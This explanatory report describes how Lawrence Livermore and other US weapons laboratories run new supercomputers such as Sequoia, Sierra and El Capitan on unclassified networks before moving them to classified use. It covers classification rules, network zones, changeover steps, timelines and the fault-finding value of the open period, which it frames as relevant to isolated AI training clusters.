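# How US weapons laboratories run new supercomputers unclassified before sealing them, and what this suggests for isolated AI training

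## Why do the US weapons laboratories keep separate classified and unclassified computers?

Three laboratories design and maintain the nuclear weapons of the United States: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Sandia National Laboratories. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency within the Department of Energy. Each laboratory runs one set of supercomputers on networks approved for secret work (the classified side) and another on unclassified networks (the open side). A large new machine often spends its first months on the open side before moving permanently to the classified side. Livermore also keeps a smaller machine of the same design on the open side. New supercomputers rarely work properly at first, and isolation makes them harder to fix. The laboratories have decades of experience with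 this problem, which a company or government would also face if it wanted to train AI models on an isolated cluster.

### From underground tests to simulation

Until the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons designers could check their calculations by exploding a device under the Nevada desert. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, describes how the computer codes of that time relied heavily on these tests. When a calculation disagreed with a test, the designers adjusted the code until the two matched, then trusted it for devices similar to the ones they had exploded. After testing stopped, the weapons stayed in service, although their designers had expected to replace them about every 25 years, and the laboratories had to vouch for ageing parts with no new tests to calibrate the codes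 against.

The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which combined new experimental facilities with much more predictive simulation. The computing part began in 1995 as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). Now called Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), it pays for the large weapons computers at all three laboratories.

The machines had to be large because the new codes had to simulate weapons in three dimensions and replace hand-adjusted factors with real physics. For most of the weapons program's history designers had simulated in one dimension, and in the 1980s and early 1990s in two, but the effects of ageing are three-dimensional. Using real physics also required much finer resolution, so the problems became thousands to millions of times larger. Randy Christensen, a Livermore code developer who became deputy head of ASCI there, estimated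 that even an entry-level simulation of a whole weapon in three dimensions would need 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. ASCI planned to reach that speed in ten years. Livermore's Purple machine came close in 2005, with a peak of about 93 teraflops, but McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that it took some 15 more years before three-dimensional codes were routinely used for design and assessment. Many scientists, including leading members of the code teams, had doubted at the start that the weapons program could rely so heavily on computing.

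### What is secret and what is not

American law treats nuclear weapons information differently from other secrets. The Atomic Energy Act, which dates from 1946, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Other government secrets are classified as "national security information" under a presidential order. According to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a document containing only national security information is normally declassified automatically at a set date or event, while Restricted Data stays classified unless the department's own reviewers declassify it.

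Restricted Data is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Livermore's main classified network can hold information up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. Seeing data at that level requires a Q clearance, which involves the same background investigation as a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government. The lower L clearance is enough for Secret national security information but not for Secret Restricted Data, because the Department of Energy considers Restricted Data more sensitive, as its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains.

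The legal definition covers most of a weapons simulation's input and output. An input file with the shape and materials of a warhead is design data, and so is a calculation of how that warhead would perform. A code can also be classified if it embodies weapon physics, but many are not. ASCI's teams at Livermore wrote both classified and unclassified tools, according to McCoy and colleagues. Many people in the Department of Defense use ALE3D, a code from the weapons program that simulates how materials deform, to study conventional weapons and blast effects. Hypre, a library of equation solvers that Livermore researchers began developing in the same years, is open-source software. A single weapons calculation can thus combine public software, a classified code and classified input.

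The computers are ordinary products. IBM built ASCI White, Livermore's weapons machine of 2000, from the nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster) of its commercial RS/6000 line. Today Livermore lists three Dell clusters, Dane, RZHound and Bengal, that all date from 2023 and have the same Intel processors and operating system. Only Bengal does classified work. The three differ in the network each is attached to and the data each has held.

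That last point applies in only one direction. The laboratories used to hand down old weapons machines for unclassified use. The national computing centre for fusion research, which opened at Livermore in 1974, began with a Control Data 6600 that the weapons program had retired. McCoy and colleagues say such transfers are now largely prohibited. Security awareness has risen, and the 6600 had a simpler memory than its successors, which made leftover data less of a concern. A laboratory that wants to use one large machine for both kinds of work therefore has to do the unclassified work first.

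### Livermore's networks today

Livermore's computing centre offers its users three environments: the Open Computing Facility, the Secure Computing Facility, and a separate secret network called iSNSI.

The Open Computing Facility has two zones for running jobs. Most of its machines, including Tuolumne, are in the Collaboration Zone. LLNL allows unclassified information there, including export-controlled information, except for two sensitive kinds of nuclear information, one of which concerns naval reactors. Those two kinds may go in the Restricted Zone, which has a smaller group of machines that includes RZHound. The two zones share some storage. According to LLNL's *Access Prerequisites*, users can reach most of the Collaboration Zone from the public internet, but they need a virtual private network or an equivalent connection from another weapons laboratory to reach the Restricted Zone.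 Nobody may log in to a Restricted Zone machine from a Collaboration Zone machine.

The open side was once a single zone. LLNL's *Bulletin 465* announced the split as part of a plan for a more open campus, which would give outside researchers, including foreign nationals from countries the US government treats as sensitive, easier access to the computers. Because more people would have access, the restricted files had to move elsewhere. Staff of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia can apply for accounts on the open side, as can members of partner universities and other collaborators with a host at the laboratory. Foreign citizens can also apply, with more paperwork.

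El Capitan, the laboratory's largest machine, is in the Secure Computing Facility, which LLNL describes as physically isolated from the open facility. The secure facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, and every user needs a Q clearance. Users at the laboratory also need an authorization for classified computing, which the laboratory reviews each year. New users collect their first password in person or receive it by post.

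The third environment, iSNSI, is for secret national security information, which is classified under presidential order. One example of its machines is Pinot, a modest cluster. Applicants need one approval for the network and another for the supercomputer. LLNL does not explain on its account page why it has a second classified network, but the clearance rules suggest that the reason is that people cleared to see ordinary secrets are often not allowed to see Restricted Data.

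### How Livermore got an unclassified centre

In the early 1990s Livermore had barely any central computers for unclassified work. The weapons program had paid for all of Livermore's large computers since the laboratory opened in 1952, and they ran on a protected network. Scientists in other fields could use a machine that the weapons program no longer needed, or work with a weapons designer who had computer time to share. Neither option helped a computational biologist much. Many scientists gave up on the central machines and bought Sun workstations for their own groups, a shift that McCoy and colleagues call the "workstation diaspora". Some had time at the national energy research computing centre, successor to the fusion centre of 1974, but they had to compete for it by submitting proposals, and in 1995 the Department of Energy decided to move that centre from Livermore to Berkeley.

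ASCI threatened to make the gap much wider. Weapons scientists would soon be computing at several teraflops while their colleagues nearby worked on desktop machines, and the two groups would have no software in common. The laboratory's director, Bruce Tarter, and its head of computing, Bill Lokke, decided that Livermore needed a permanent unclassified centre. They gave the job to Michel McCoy, who had just taken over the computing centre.

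The difficulty was legal as well as financial. Each program had to pay for its own work, so money for the weapons program could not be spent on the others. But the laboratory as an institution could pay for things that everybody used, such as the library and the roads. After a couple of failed attempts, Eugene Brooks, a Livermore researcher and an early advocate of parallel computing, found a scheme that fitted the rule, in which the laboratory would buy a computer and the programs would buy shares in it. For $100,000, a program got a tenth of a $1 million machine until it was retired, and the laboratory covered staff and maintenance. A share cost less than equivalent workstations, and its owner could also run problems that no workstation could handle. The laboratory's lawyers and the local federal field office needed some persuading. People at Los Alamos and Sandia raised questions about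 legality and cost, though both laboratories later built unclassified centres of their own.

The result was Multiprogrammatic and Institutional Computing (M&IC), which began in fiscal year 1997. *Sharing the Power of Supercomputers* (2001), in the laboratory's magazine S&TR, dates it to 1996. Both dates are correct if it began between October and December 1996, because the federal fiscal year starts in October. Its first machine, the Compass cluster, had 80 processors. By late 2001 M&IC had more than a thousand users, including outside collaborators, and a committee of scientists from the research divisions oversaw it. McCoy is a principal source for both accounts, so they may make the winning over of sceptical colleagues sound a little rosier than it was.

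The weapons program benefited from the arrangement. LLNL's *M&IC Capability Cluster (MCR)*, a procurement document for a later cluster, describes how the two programs divided the cost of shared equipment on the open side. For instance, the weapons program paid for about 80 percent of the archive storage, and M&IC bought the file system for users' home directories. M&IC also took risks that ASCI, under pressure to deliver the largest machines, was reluctant to take. It bought big, cheap clusters running the free Linux operating system, and they worked well enough that from 2007 ASC bought similar ones for everyday weapons calculations. The programs' budgets no longer match the split between the open and classified networks. LLNL names both ASC and M&IC as programs behind Tuolumne, on the open side, and Bengal, on the classified side.

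### The life of a machine

Before a large weapons computer arrives, a laboratory installs an *early-access system*, a small machine with the same hardware or the previous generation of it, on which programmers can start to adapt their codes. For El Capitan, Livermore installed three in 2022: Tioga in the Collaboration Zone, RZVernal in the Restricted Zone and Tenaya on the classified side.

The *open period* is the months when the large machine itself runs on the open side before it moves. *Early science* is unclassified research done at large scale during the open period, which helps to test the machine. The *changeover* is the move to the classified side, when staff wipe the machine, connect it to the classified network and check that it still works properly. Livermore learned that the timing matters in the mid-1990s, with a machine made by the British-owned company Meiko. The computing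 centre moved it to the classified side early because weapons programmers were impatient to use it, and discovered serious performance faults in its processors only afterwards. Most of the manufacturer's engineers were British citizens, so Livermore's staff had to escort them around the secure computer floor while they looked for the cause.

A *companion system* is a smaller machine of the same design that stays unclassified permanently. The laboratory's press release on Newswise, *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list*, describes Tuolumne as El Capitan's largest unclassified companion.

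An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. LLNL describes its Secure Computing Facility as physically isolated, which may or may not mean the same thing. Users of iSNSI, one of the classified networks, can get access to a service that transfers files in from the unclassified side.

Livermore has bought machines in pairs since the start of ASCI. IBM delivered a separate unclassified system with Blue Pacific, and ASCI White had an unclassified counterpart called Frost. The table lists the four main pairs and the year each machine was installed.

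| Classified machine | Year | Companion on the open side | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Pacific | 1998 | Blue | 1998 |
| Sequoia | 2012 | Vulcan | 2012 |
| Sierra | 2018 | Lassen | 2018 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | Tuolumne | 2024 |

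## How does a new supercomputer move from open use to classified use?

When Livermore moves a supercomputer to classified use, the racks almost certainly stay in place and only the connections change. El Capitan fills 87 liquid-cooled cabinets, and the laboratory guarded the room around them even while the machine did unclassified work. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) describes a reporter's visit on dedication day, when he could carry a phone through an area where the laboratory normally bans electronics. For the older Sequoia, *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY13 Implementation Plan, Volume 2* (Meisner, 2012) listed assembling the racks in their building and moving the system to the classified network as separate steps.

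### El Capitan, from delivery to production

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built El Capitan around AMD processors and delivered the compute blades, the trays that hold the processors, between March and May 2024. The first racks appeared on the June 2024 Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that Livermore's system administrators got access in June and that the first users followed, in the Collaboration Zone of the open side. The laboratory accepted the machine in October, formally agreeing that HPE had met the contract's requirements.

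El Capitan took first place on the November 2024 list with 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 quintillion calculations a second. In December, Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* that senior Livermore officials expected the machine to enter the classified network in mid-March 2025. NBC Bay Area covered the dedication on 9 January 2025.

The computing centre gave its users the details at a meeting on 13 March. *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025), the slides for that meeting, said that the move would start on Monday 17 March. The machine's main file system would be empty after the move, and users should plan to lose anything they had left there. "Friendly" early users, people willing to work on an unfinished machine and report what broke, would check that it still worked. Programmers from the three weapons laboratories would adapt and validate their codes. HPE and the laboratory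 had development work to finish, and a wider group could then explore the machine, with "no promises on production cycles". Production would begin in September.

The supercomputer moved to classified use on schedule. LeGendre and Bertsch's chart of jobs on the open side ends on 16 March, and early users were running classified work by July, when the pair wrote their summary.

For El Capitan, production meant joining the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign (ATCC), the process by which the three laboratories divide time on NNSA's largest machines, six months at a time. In August the machine was still in "limited availability". *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Workshop* (Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues, 2025) gave 22 September as the start of the next campaign, ATCC-20. LLNL's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026), part of its annual report, dates the official transition to classified production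 to September 2025, without giving the day, after "six months of final preparation". By 14 October, El Capitan was part of ATCC-20 and Sierra had retired (Gonsiorowski, *LC User Meeting*, 2025). In March 2026, El Capitan was in the following campaign (LLNL, *LC User Meeting*, 2026).

In the March slides, England and colleagues listed finishing work for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievement in supercomputing, among the first activities after the move. The deadline was 15 April. This work seems out of place on a classified machine, because entrants publish their results. The annual report mostly explains it, since it counts the project that won the prize in November 2025 among the unclassified research that El Capitan did before the move. (The report dates the end of that research to March 2024, an evident misprint for 2025, because HPE had only begun to deliver the machine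 in March 2024.) It is unclear which computer the teams used after 17 March, if they still needed one. They may only have been analysing and writing up their results. They could also have used Tuolumne, which stayed on the open side and took jobs of up to 256 nodes, or larger ones by arrangement. Late runs on El Capitan are also possible, but the teams would then have had to get their results out of a classified system.

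### What the changeover involves

Livermore's slides and milestone reports describe some steps of the changeover. The best guides to the other steps are the rules that apply on the classified side and similar work at Los Alamos and Sandia.

**Readiness.** NNSA set a formal milestone requiring El Capitan to be certified "ready for integration into the classified computing environment" by 30 September 2025. HPE had to finish its deliveries and demonstrate the machine's performance, the basic system software had to work, and the laboratory had to tell users at all three sites how they would get access and support. At least three unclassified codes from the weapons program also had to run on the machine. Livermore used Ares, Marbl and Miranda, which ran on between 2,048 and 4,096 of its 11,104 nodes. LeGendre and Bertsch's written summary dates from four months after the move, so Livermore did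 not wait for the paperwork before moving the machine, though it may have completed the underlying checks by then.

El Capitan had to move from the Collaboration Zone, which has links to the public internet, to the physically isolated Secure Computing Facility. Staff presumably cut the old links before making new ones, because it is hard to see how the laboratory could permit the machine to connect the two sides. Pankajakshan and colleagues' diagram of the finished system includes four edge routers, the laboratory's classified network and two further networks for storage, so staff had several kinds of connection to deal with.

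Shared equipment complicates this step. Sequoia's 55-petabyte file system, Grove, was designed to serve other Livermore machines as well. Under Meisner's plan, staff would test Grove on the open side and then migrate it to the classified side as a separate project, due by the end of September 2013, seven months after the computer's planned move.

Users knew that El Capitan's 401-petabyte main file system would restart empty. It is less clear how the laboratory cleared it, or whether it treated other storage the same way, including the 21 petabytes of solid-state drives close to the processors. The purpose was probably to keep files and programs from many outside users off the classified network and to give staff a known starting point, since the old data was all unclassified and contained no secrets to protect. Whether wiping is enough to achieve this depends on what else on a machine can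 hold data.

**System software.** Reinstalling the system software would also guard against tampering during the open months that could otherwise carry over into classified use. That Livermore did this with El Capitan is an inference. *FY19 ASC L2 Milestone 6813 Place Astra (Vanguard1) in operation* (Monk and Ogden, 2019) describes a similar step at Sandia in 2019. A machine called Astra ran HPE's own software on Sandia's open network, and staff replaced it with TOSS, the weapons laboratories' shared operating system, for use on the Sandia Restricted Network. They first had to gain a good understanding of HPE's installation tools. El Capitan already ran TOSS in its open period, so Livermore could have reinstalled the same system from a trusted copy, and most of what its staff had learned would still have applied.

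Many people who had used El Capitan in the open months must have lost access, because they had no Q clearance. Others moved over from Sierra, the machine it was replacing. In August, Pankajakshan and colleagues told users that their Sierra accounts and computing time allocations already worked on El Capitan. They also warned users to keep separate SSH keys, the files that identify a user to a remote computer, for the Collaboration Zone, the Restricted Zone and the classified side. A key stolen from an open machine would then not work elsewhere.

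**Vendor access.** HPE and AMD staff continued to help users after the move, and the August workshop named four of them. The slides don't make clear whether they could log in to the classified machine or worked from descriptions of the problem. On Sierra, which IBM built, several weapons codes were causing part of the job-scheduling software to hang in March 2019. IBM's engineers could not simply run those codes because of export controls. *Sierra System Status* (Gyllenhaal, 2019) reports that laboratory staff were still trying to write a test program that triggered the same fault but was free of those controls, so that they could give it to IBM. Export controls apply to unclassified programs too, and the laboratory would have even less freedom to share a classified code.

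**Approval to operate.** An official must normally accept the security risks of a US government computer system before it goes into use. El Capitan presumably needed an approval for the classified network that covered its new connections, users and data, although neither the March slides nor the milestone summary mentions one. Security rules can also change what runs on the machine. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2023) about a new set of clusters describe an untested software upgrade that the secure system needed to comply with security rules. The laboratory had little time and few people to test it. Staff ran what they called a "mini-acceptance", then confirmed that real codes worked during a short period with early users. The open and secure clusters appear to have been separate machines, so this was not a changeover. Even so, months of testing on the open side may not cover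 the exact software that the classified side requires.

Moving a machine changes its storage, its login system and possibly its software, and any of these changes can break a program that previously ran well. The friendly users at Livermore were looking for this kind of damage. *High Performance Computing Operations Review Report* (Cupps, 2014), which summarizes a meeting of six Department of Energy laboratories, recommends automating the acceptance tests so that staff can repeat them after every change, and running validation for as long as the machine is in service. It does not specifically discuss moves to classified use.

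The formal requirement can be modest. For Sequoia, Meisner's plan asked for at least one user to adapt a code to the machine on the classified network and write a memo certifying that it had run. Livermore usually had similar hardware on the classified side by the time a full system moved. LLNL's *Level-2 Milestone 6007* covered deploying Sierra's early-access system to the secret network, and El Capitan's small precursor Tenaya had been there since 2022. Staff could use these smaller systems to find out which programs and settings caused trouble behind the air gap before they had to fix the same problems on a machine of more than 11,000 nodes.

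### How long it took for three machines

Sequoia moved first, after IBM delivered and deployed it in early 2012. Meisner's July 2012 plan scheduled acceptance for 30 September, unclassified science runs through January 2013 and the move to classified use for mid-February. *The Sequoia System and Facilities Integration Story* (2012), the abstract of an SC12 conference talk, gave March as the expected start of production. NNSA announced on 17 April 2013 that the transition was complete (R&D World, *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work*, 2013). According to Johnston's *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (2013), the machine now worked only for the ASC program, and the unclassified months had given NNSA's researchers and IBM time to remove faults.

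Sierra's schedule was similar. In February 2018, a little over half of the machine was still to be installed. Bertsch (2018), in *Sierra ATS Update*, expected the first users that month, acceptance in the third quarter, science runs in the fourth and the move to the classified network in early 2019. Newswise's *TOP500 Revealed* reported that Sierra ranked third in the world that June, before Livermore had accepted it. In August, LLNL's *LC Systems Update* (2018) put acceptance at about 1 October and the move to the classified network in about mid-January. I-Connect007's *Sierra Reaches Higher Altitudes, Takes No. 2 Spot* reported that the laboratory accepted Sierra in October and that classified production was expected in early 2019. insideHPC's *Sierra* (2019), a notice for a talk in February 2019, describes months of open science before the switch to classified use.

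Production came slightly later than the laboratory wanted. At the end of March 2019, when Sierra should have been on the classified side for two months, Gyllenhaal told users that the half-yearly campaign had just begun on the other large machines. Sierra would join when it was ready, around 17 April or perhaps 1 May. IBM had delivered a fix for a fault that made jobs fail at launch, but it added an unexpected 50-second delay. Users' codes also found faulty graphics processors better than the laboratory's own diagnostics did. Gyllenhaal warned that Sierra would "not be perfect" when it opened to everyone. HPCwire's *LLNL's Lassen Supercomputer Leaps to No. 10 on TOP500 List* (2019) confirms that Sierra was in production by 19 June.

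The table puts the three machines side by side. Where only a planned date is available, the number of months is an estimate.

| | Sequoia | Sierra | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of open period | End of June 2012, when installation was due to finish (planned) | Second half of February 2018, first users (planned) | June 2024 or soon after (actual) |
| Acceptance | 30 September 2012 (planned) | October 2018 (actual) | October 2024 (actual) |
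| Move to classified side | Mid-February 2013 (planned) | Mid-January 2019 (planned) | From 17 March 2025 (actual) |
| Classified production | March 2013 (planned); transition complete by 17 April (actual) | 17 April to 1 May 2019 (planned); by 19 June (actual) | September 2025 (actual) |
| **Months in open period** | 7 to 8 | About 11 | Up to 9 |
| **Months from acceptance to move** | 4 to 5 | About 3 | About 5 |
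| **Months from move to production** | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 | About 6 |

The open periods are not directly comparable, because Sierra's includes months in which IBM was still delivering nodes and users had only part of the machine. The open time after acceptance is a better measure of how long each laboratory team had a complete, working system, and it was between three and five months for all three machines.

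The wait for production seems to have grown from one or two months to six. Some of this increase may be real, since El Capitan had a new type of processor and new storage hardware, and it was the largest system yet to use Flux, Livermore's own job-scheduling software. But the "production" dates are not quite comparable, because NNSA's announcement about Sequoia marked the end of the transition, while El Capitan's date marks the start of a campaign. Campaigns begin about every six months, in spring and autumn. El Capitan moved in the middle of March 2025, too late to be ready for the spring campaign, so the next regular opening was in September. Sierra had joined its campaign some weeks late. During El Capitan's six-month wait, people who had accounts from Sierra could use it to prepare their codes.

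### Why the machines do not come back

Livermore's large weapons machines have stayed on the classified side until they retired. HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020) reports that Sequoia ran for eight years, about seven of them after it moved to classified use. LLNL's page *Sierra* lists the Sierra machine as a former system, still in the Secure Computing Facility.

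When a supercomputer moves from open to classified use, files that staff forget to delete reveal no secrets, because the machine holds only unclassified data, which the classified side is allowed to hold. If a machine moved the other way, a leftover file could expose weapons data to anyone who found it. The laboratory would have to be confident that nothing secret remained in any part that can store information. Sierra had many such parts, including a 1.6-terabyte solid-state drive in each of its 4,320 nodes and a shared file system designed for 154 petabytes. Waiting would not help, because Restricted Data has no date on which it automatically stops being secret. This reasoning fits the near-prohibition McCoy and colleagues describe on handing old weapons machines down to unclassified users.

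Livermore would also gain little from returning a retiring machine to unclassified use. By then the machine is expensive to run for the work it does. Sequoia, for example, was less than a fifth as power-efficient as the newer Sierra. The laboratory also needed Sequoia's floor space for El Capitan, and its unclassified users already had newer computers. Borrowing a machine back in mid-life for a single large unclassified calculation would be harder still. Staff would have to clear it to the satisfaction of the security authorities, run the calculation, and then repeat the changeover. El Capitan's changeover alone took six months, counting the time until it was back in regular service for the weapons program.

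## What is gained by running a new machine unclassified first?

Livermore's staff value the open period mostly for finding faults. It also lets manufacturers' engineers help without security clearances, gives scientists a rare chance to run very large problems, and shows the public what the laboratory has bought. It may attract recruits too.

In his 2019 conference slides, *Sierra: Science on a Mission*, Rob Neely, a manager in Livermore's weapons computing program, described early science as the time when friendly users help to "shake down" a system. Users put up with incomplete or buggy software, random hardware failures, and restarts with little warning. In return, a team could sometimes have all of Sierra for as long as its program kept running.

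### Faults that appear only at full scale

ASCI White, Livermore's weapons supercomputer of 2000, nearly failed. McCoy and colleagues recall that its nodes broke down at random, so long calculations could not finish. Livermore could not accept the machine, and IBM had about $100 million tied up in it. Engineers spent weeks tracing the failures to the interposers, small connectors that carry signals between circuit boards or sockets. After several quick fixes failed, IBM spent more weeks taking apart every node to replace the interposers with ones made to a new specification. White entered classified service only after its dedication in August 2001.

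White may not have been entirely unclassified during this period. A schedule from the time, which McCoy and colleagues reproduce, shows IBM delivering the machine in two parts. One part, with 376 nodes, did science runs. The other, with 136 nodes, ran presumably classified calculations for the weapons program's 2000 milestone. The laboratory later combined the two parts. IBM's engineers may therefore have made some of their repairs on the classified side.

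Livermore had two crises while assembling Sequoia. First, pins were bent on the node cards, the boards that each hold 32 processors, and IBM could have lost tens of millions of dollars if it hadn't found a way to repair them. Then technicians noticed reddish water flowing through the racks and shut the machine down at once. The supplier of the cooling pumps had sprayed on too much red paint, which was flaking off into the water. Flushing and filtering the whole system took weeks. McCoy and colleagues say that every major machine Livermore bought had at least one crisis on this scale.

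A fault that is rare in any one part becomes frequent in a machine with enough parts. El Capitan has more than 44,500 processors. If each failed once in ten years, one would fail about every two hours. A test system with 100 of the same processors would run for about five weeks between failures, and its owners might never notice a pattern. Other faults arise when parts interact, for instance when thousands of nodes send data over the network at once. Testing individual processors would not have revealed Sequoia's paint flakes either.

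The scientists who ran a tsunami model on El Capitan in early 2025 had to restart the whole simulation if a single processor failed. According to S&TR's *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026), they began with 340 processors and doubled the number in each run until they reached 43,520, because performance could drop at any size. The last run used 128 times as many processors as the first and was about 101 times as fast, a good result for such a new machine.

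A second team simulated rocket exhaust on El Capitan, and the laboratory supported it mainly to test the system. In LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025), Scott Futral, who leads a software group at the computing centre, said the biggest benefit to the weapons program was finding hardware and software problems that appear only when the full machine is working. The computing took relatively little time, and most of the effort went into debugging. LLNL does not list the problems or say how many there were, so it is hard to judge how much trouble they would have caused later.

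Running a machine unclassified first does not expose every problem. White's software for passing messages between processors performed poorly in large calculations, and IBM and Livermore did not fully solve this until Purple arrived in 2005. Meanwhile, one weapons team spent many months writing a workaround for a simulation that ran for 39 days, then abandoned the workaround once IBM had fixed the problem. Sierra's users were still finding faulty graphics processors when the machine was due to enter production.

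### Help from engineers without clearances

When a fault appears on an open machine, the manufacturer can send whoever understands it best. Its engineers can run the failing program themselves, often from their own offices, and take the error logs away to study. On a classified machine, an engineer without a clearance needs an escort, as the British engineers did when they worked on Livermore's Meiko machine in the 1990s. Someone also has to check that a log or memory copy contains no secrets before it leaves the building. Escorts would add a lot of delay and expense to a repair like White's, in which a company flies in enough people to dismantle an entire supercomputer.

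The open period matters less for tuning software, because much of that work happens earlier. For Sierra, specialists from IBM and NVIDIA worked with Livermore's programmers in a group called the Center of Excellence. McCoy and colleagues estimate that preparing codes for Sierra took a quarter of all the laboratory's coding effort over four years. The laboratory also didn't expect to finish during the open months. According to Neely's slides, the goal was to have the main codes fully optimized within one to two years of Sierra's deployment.

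The open period also gives programmers a chance to tune software on the full machine. The outside scientists' unclassified tsunami model relies on MFEM, an open-source library from Livermore that divides a physical space into small elements and solves equations on them. To run the model across El Capitan, the library's programmers sped up its calculations and reduced its memory use. Tzanio Kolev, who leads the MFEM project, told S&TR that these changes would directly benefit the laboratory's proprietary codes that use the library on El Capitan.

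The rocket team's paper, *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), has co-authors from AMD and HPE, which made El Capitan, and from NVIDIA, AMD's main competitor in graphics processors. The team used a new AMD compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, to fit a larger problem into El Capitan's memory.

### What scientists ran, and what they found

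For part of 2012, Livermore staff combined Sequoia with its companion system, Vulcan, which they were preparing at the same time. The combined machine had a peak of 25 petaflops (25 quadrillion calculations a second). Staff separated the two systems before Sequoia moved. Scientists used this period to study earthquakes, the behaviour of materials, and how lasers interact with plasma, the hot ionized gas in fusion experiments.

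The best-known result was Cardioid, a model of the electrical signals that make the human heart contract. Livermore and IBM wrote it, and the laboratory chose it partly because the public would understand it. Earlier models could simulate only a few heartbeats. Cardioid simulated hundreds in one run and eventually kept pace with a real heart beating 60 times a minute. The team also simulated a drug that made the heartbeat irregular, which McCoy and colleagues call a first. The code was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize and sustained about 10 petaflops. It probably reached that speed on Sequoia alone, because McCoy and colleagues put its efficiency at just over 50 percent, which fits Sequoia's peak of 20 petaflops better than the combined machine's 25.

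Much of the other early science on Sequoia was close to the weapons program's interests. Johnston lists simulations of turbulence by Los Alamos, the metal tantalum by Sandia, and the electronic structure of heavy metals by Livermore. Another team used all 1,572,864 of Sequoia's processor cores to simulate powerful lasers striking dense plasma. All this work was unclassified, but some of it would have been useful to weapons scientists even if nobody had published it.

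Sierra's open-science campaign in 2018 began with a problem that another machine had already solved. A team simulated a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco, using 25.8 billion grid points. The calculation took 10.3 hours on 85 percent of Cori, a large unclassified supercomputer at Berkeley, and the same time on 6 percent of Sierra. The two runs agreed on the strongest ground motion to ten decimal places. The test showed that Sierra was fast and that it computed correctly, at least for this program. In August the team doubled the highest frequency of shaking it could model, which took 16 times as much computing.

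Physicists used Sierra to calculate how long a neutron survives outside an atomic nucleus. Two kinds of experiment give different answers, about 879 and 887 seconds, and theory might show which is right. The preliminary result had a quarter of the uncertainty of the next best calculation, according to Neely, but was still too imprecise to decide between them. Another group had preliminary results from modelling RAS, a protein involved in many cancers. In October 2018, another team used about 98 billion grid cells to simulate two fluids mixing in a sphere, a problem in fusion research.

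The tsunami project reached El Capitan almost by chance. Stefan Henneking, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin and a former Livermore intern, met Kolev at a conference in November 2024 and described his work on early warnings. Kolev suggested using El Capitan while it was still open. On 2 March 2025, two weeks before the machine moved, the team ran a calculation with 55.5 trillion unknowns, which S&TR describes as the largest of its kind. The resulting system calculates in advance how pressure sensors on the seabed would respond to movements of the sea floor, so it would need only 0.2 seconds to produce a forecast during an earthquake. The team tested it on a simulated earthquake off the Pacific Northwest, using 600 hypothetical sensors.

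This work, described in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* by Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025), won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize. Only three of the paper's eight authors worked at Livermore. The rocket team, led by Georgia Tech, was a finalist for the same prize. It used all of El Capitan and more than 100 trillion grid points to simulate the exhaust of 33 engines firing together.

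Both teams could do much of their work elsewhere. The tsunami researchers also ran their model on Perlmutter, at the national energy research computing centre in Berkeley, and on Alps in Switzerland. *NERSC-Supported Research Wins Gordon Bell Prize* (Ball, 2025) credits the Berkeley centre with supporting the project. The rocket team ran its largest calculation on Frontier, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge. LLNL's announcement reports that this run was about twice as large as the one on El Capitan, although it also quotes the team's leader, Spencer Bryngelson, as saying that no other machine could run a problem the size of the El Capitan one at full resolution "without compromises". El Capitan probably made the work easier, because its processors share one pool of memory, but the United States would not have lost this kind of research altogether if Livermore had sealed the machine at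 once.

### Rankings, publicity and recruits

A high place on the Top500 list can protect a laboratory's budget. In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator ran Linpack, the list's standard test, about five times as fast as ASCI White. The political reaction in Washington was fierce, and a Senate staff member spent a day at Livermore questioning McCoy and Mark Seager, the computing centre's chief architect, about the failure. It did not help to point out that the Japanese project had cost around $600 million, including its building, and White less than $100 million. The criticism subsided only after November 2004, when the first quarter of Livermore's BlueGene/L took first place. BlueGene/L could run a narrower range of programs than the Earth Simulator, but the critics cared more about the ranking.

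Livermore's managers hoped that joining Sequoia to Vulcan would keep them in first place. The combined machine scored more than 20 petaflops on Linpack. McCoy worried that this might break the rules and asked Horst Simon, one of the list's leaders, who confirmed that the organizers would not accept the score. Livermore had said publicly that the two would be separate systems in permanent use, so the combined machine was only temporary. Sequoia alone scored 16.3 petaflops and placed second to Oak Ridge's Titan, which scored 17.6.

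This must date from the November 2012 list, although McCoy and colleagues give November 2013. Johnston reported in April 2013 that Sequoia had dropped to second place on the November 2012 list. By November 2013, Sequoia had been on the classified side for months, and staff could no longer have connected it to Vulcan.

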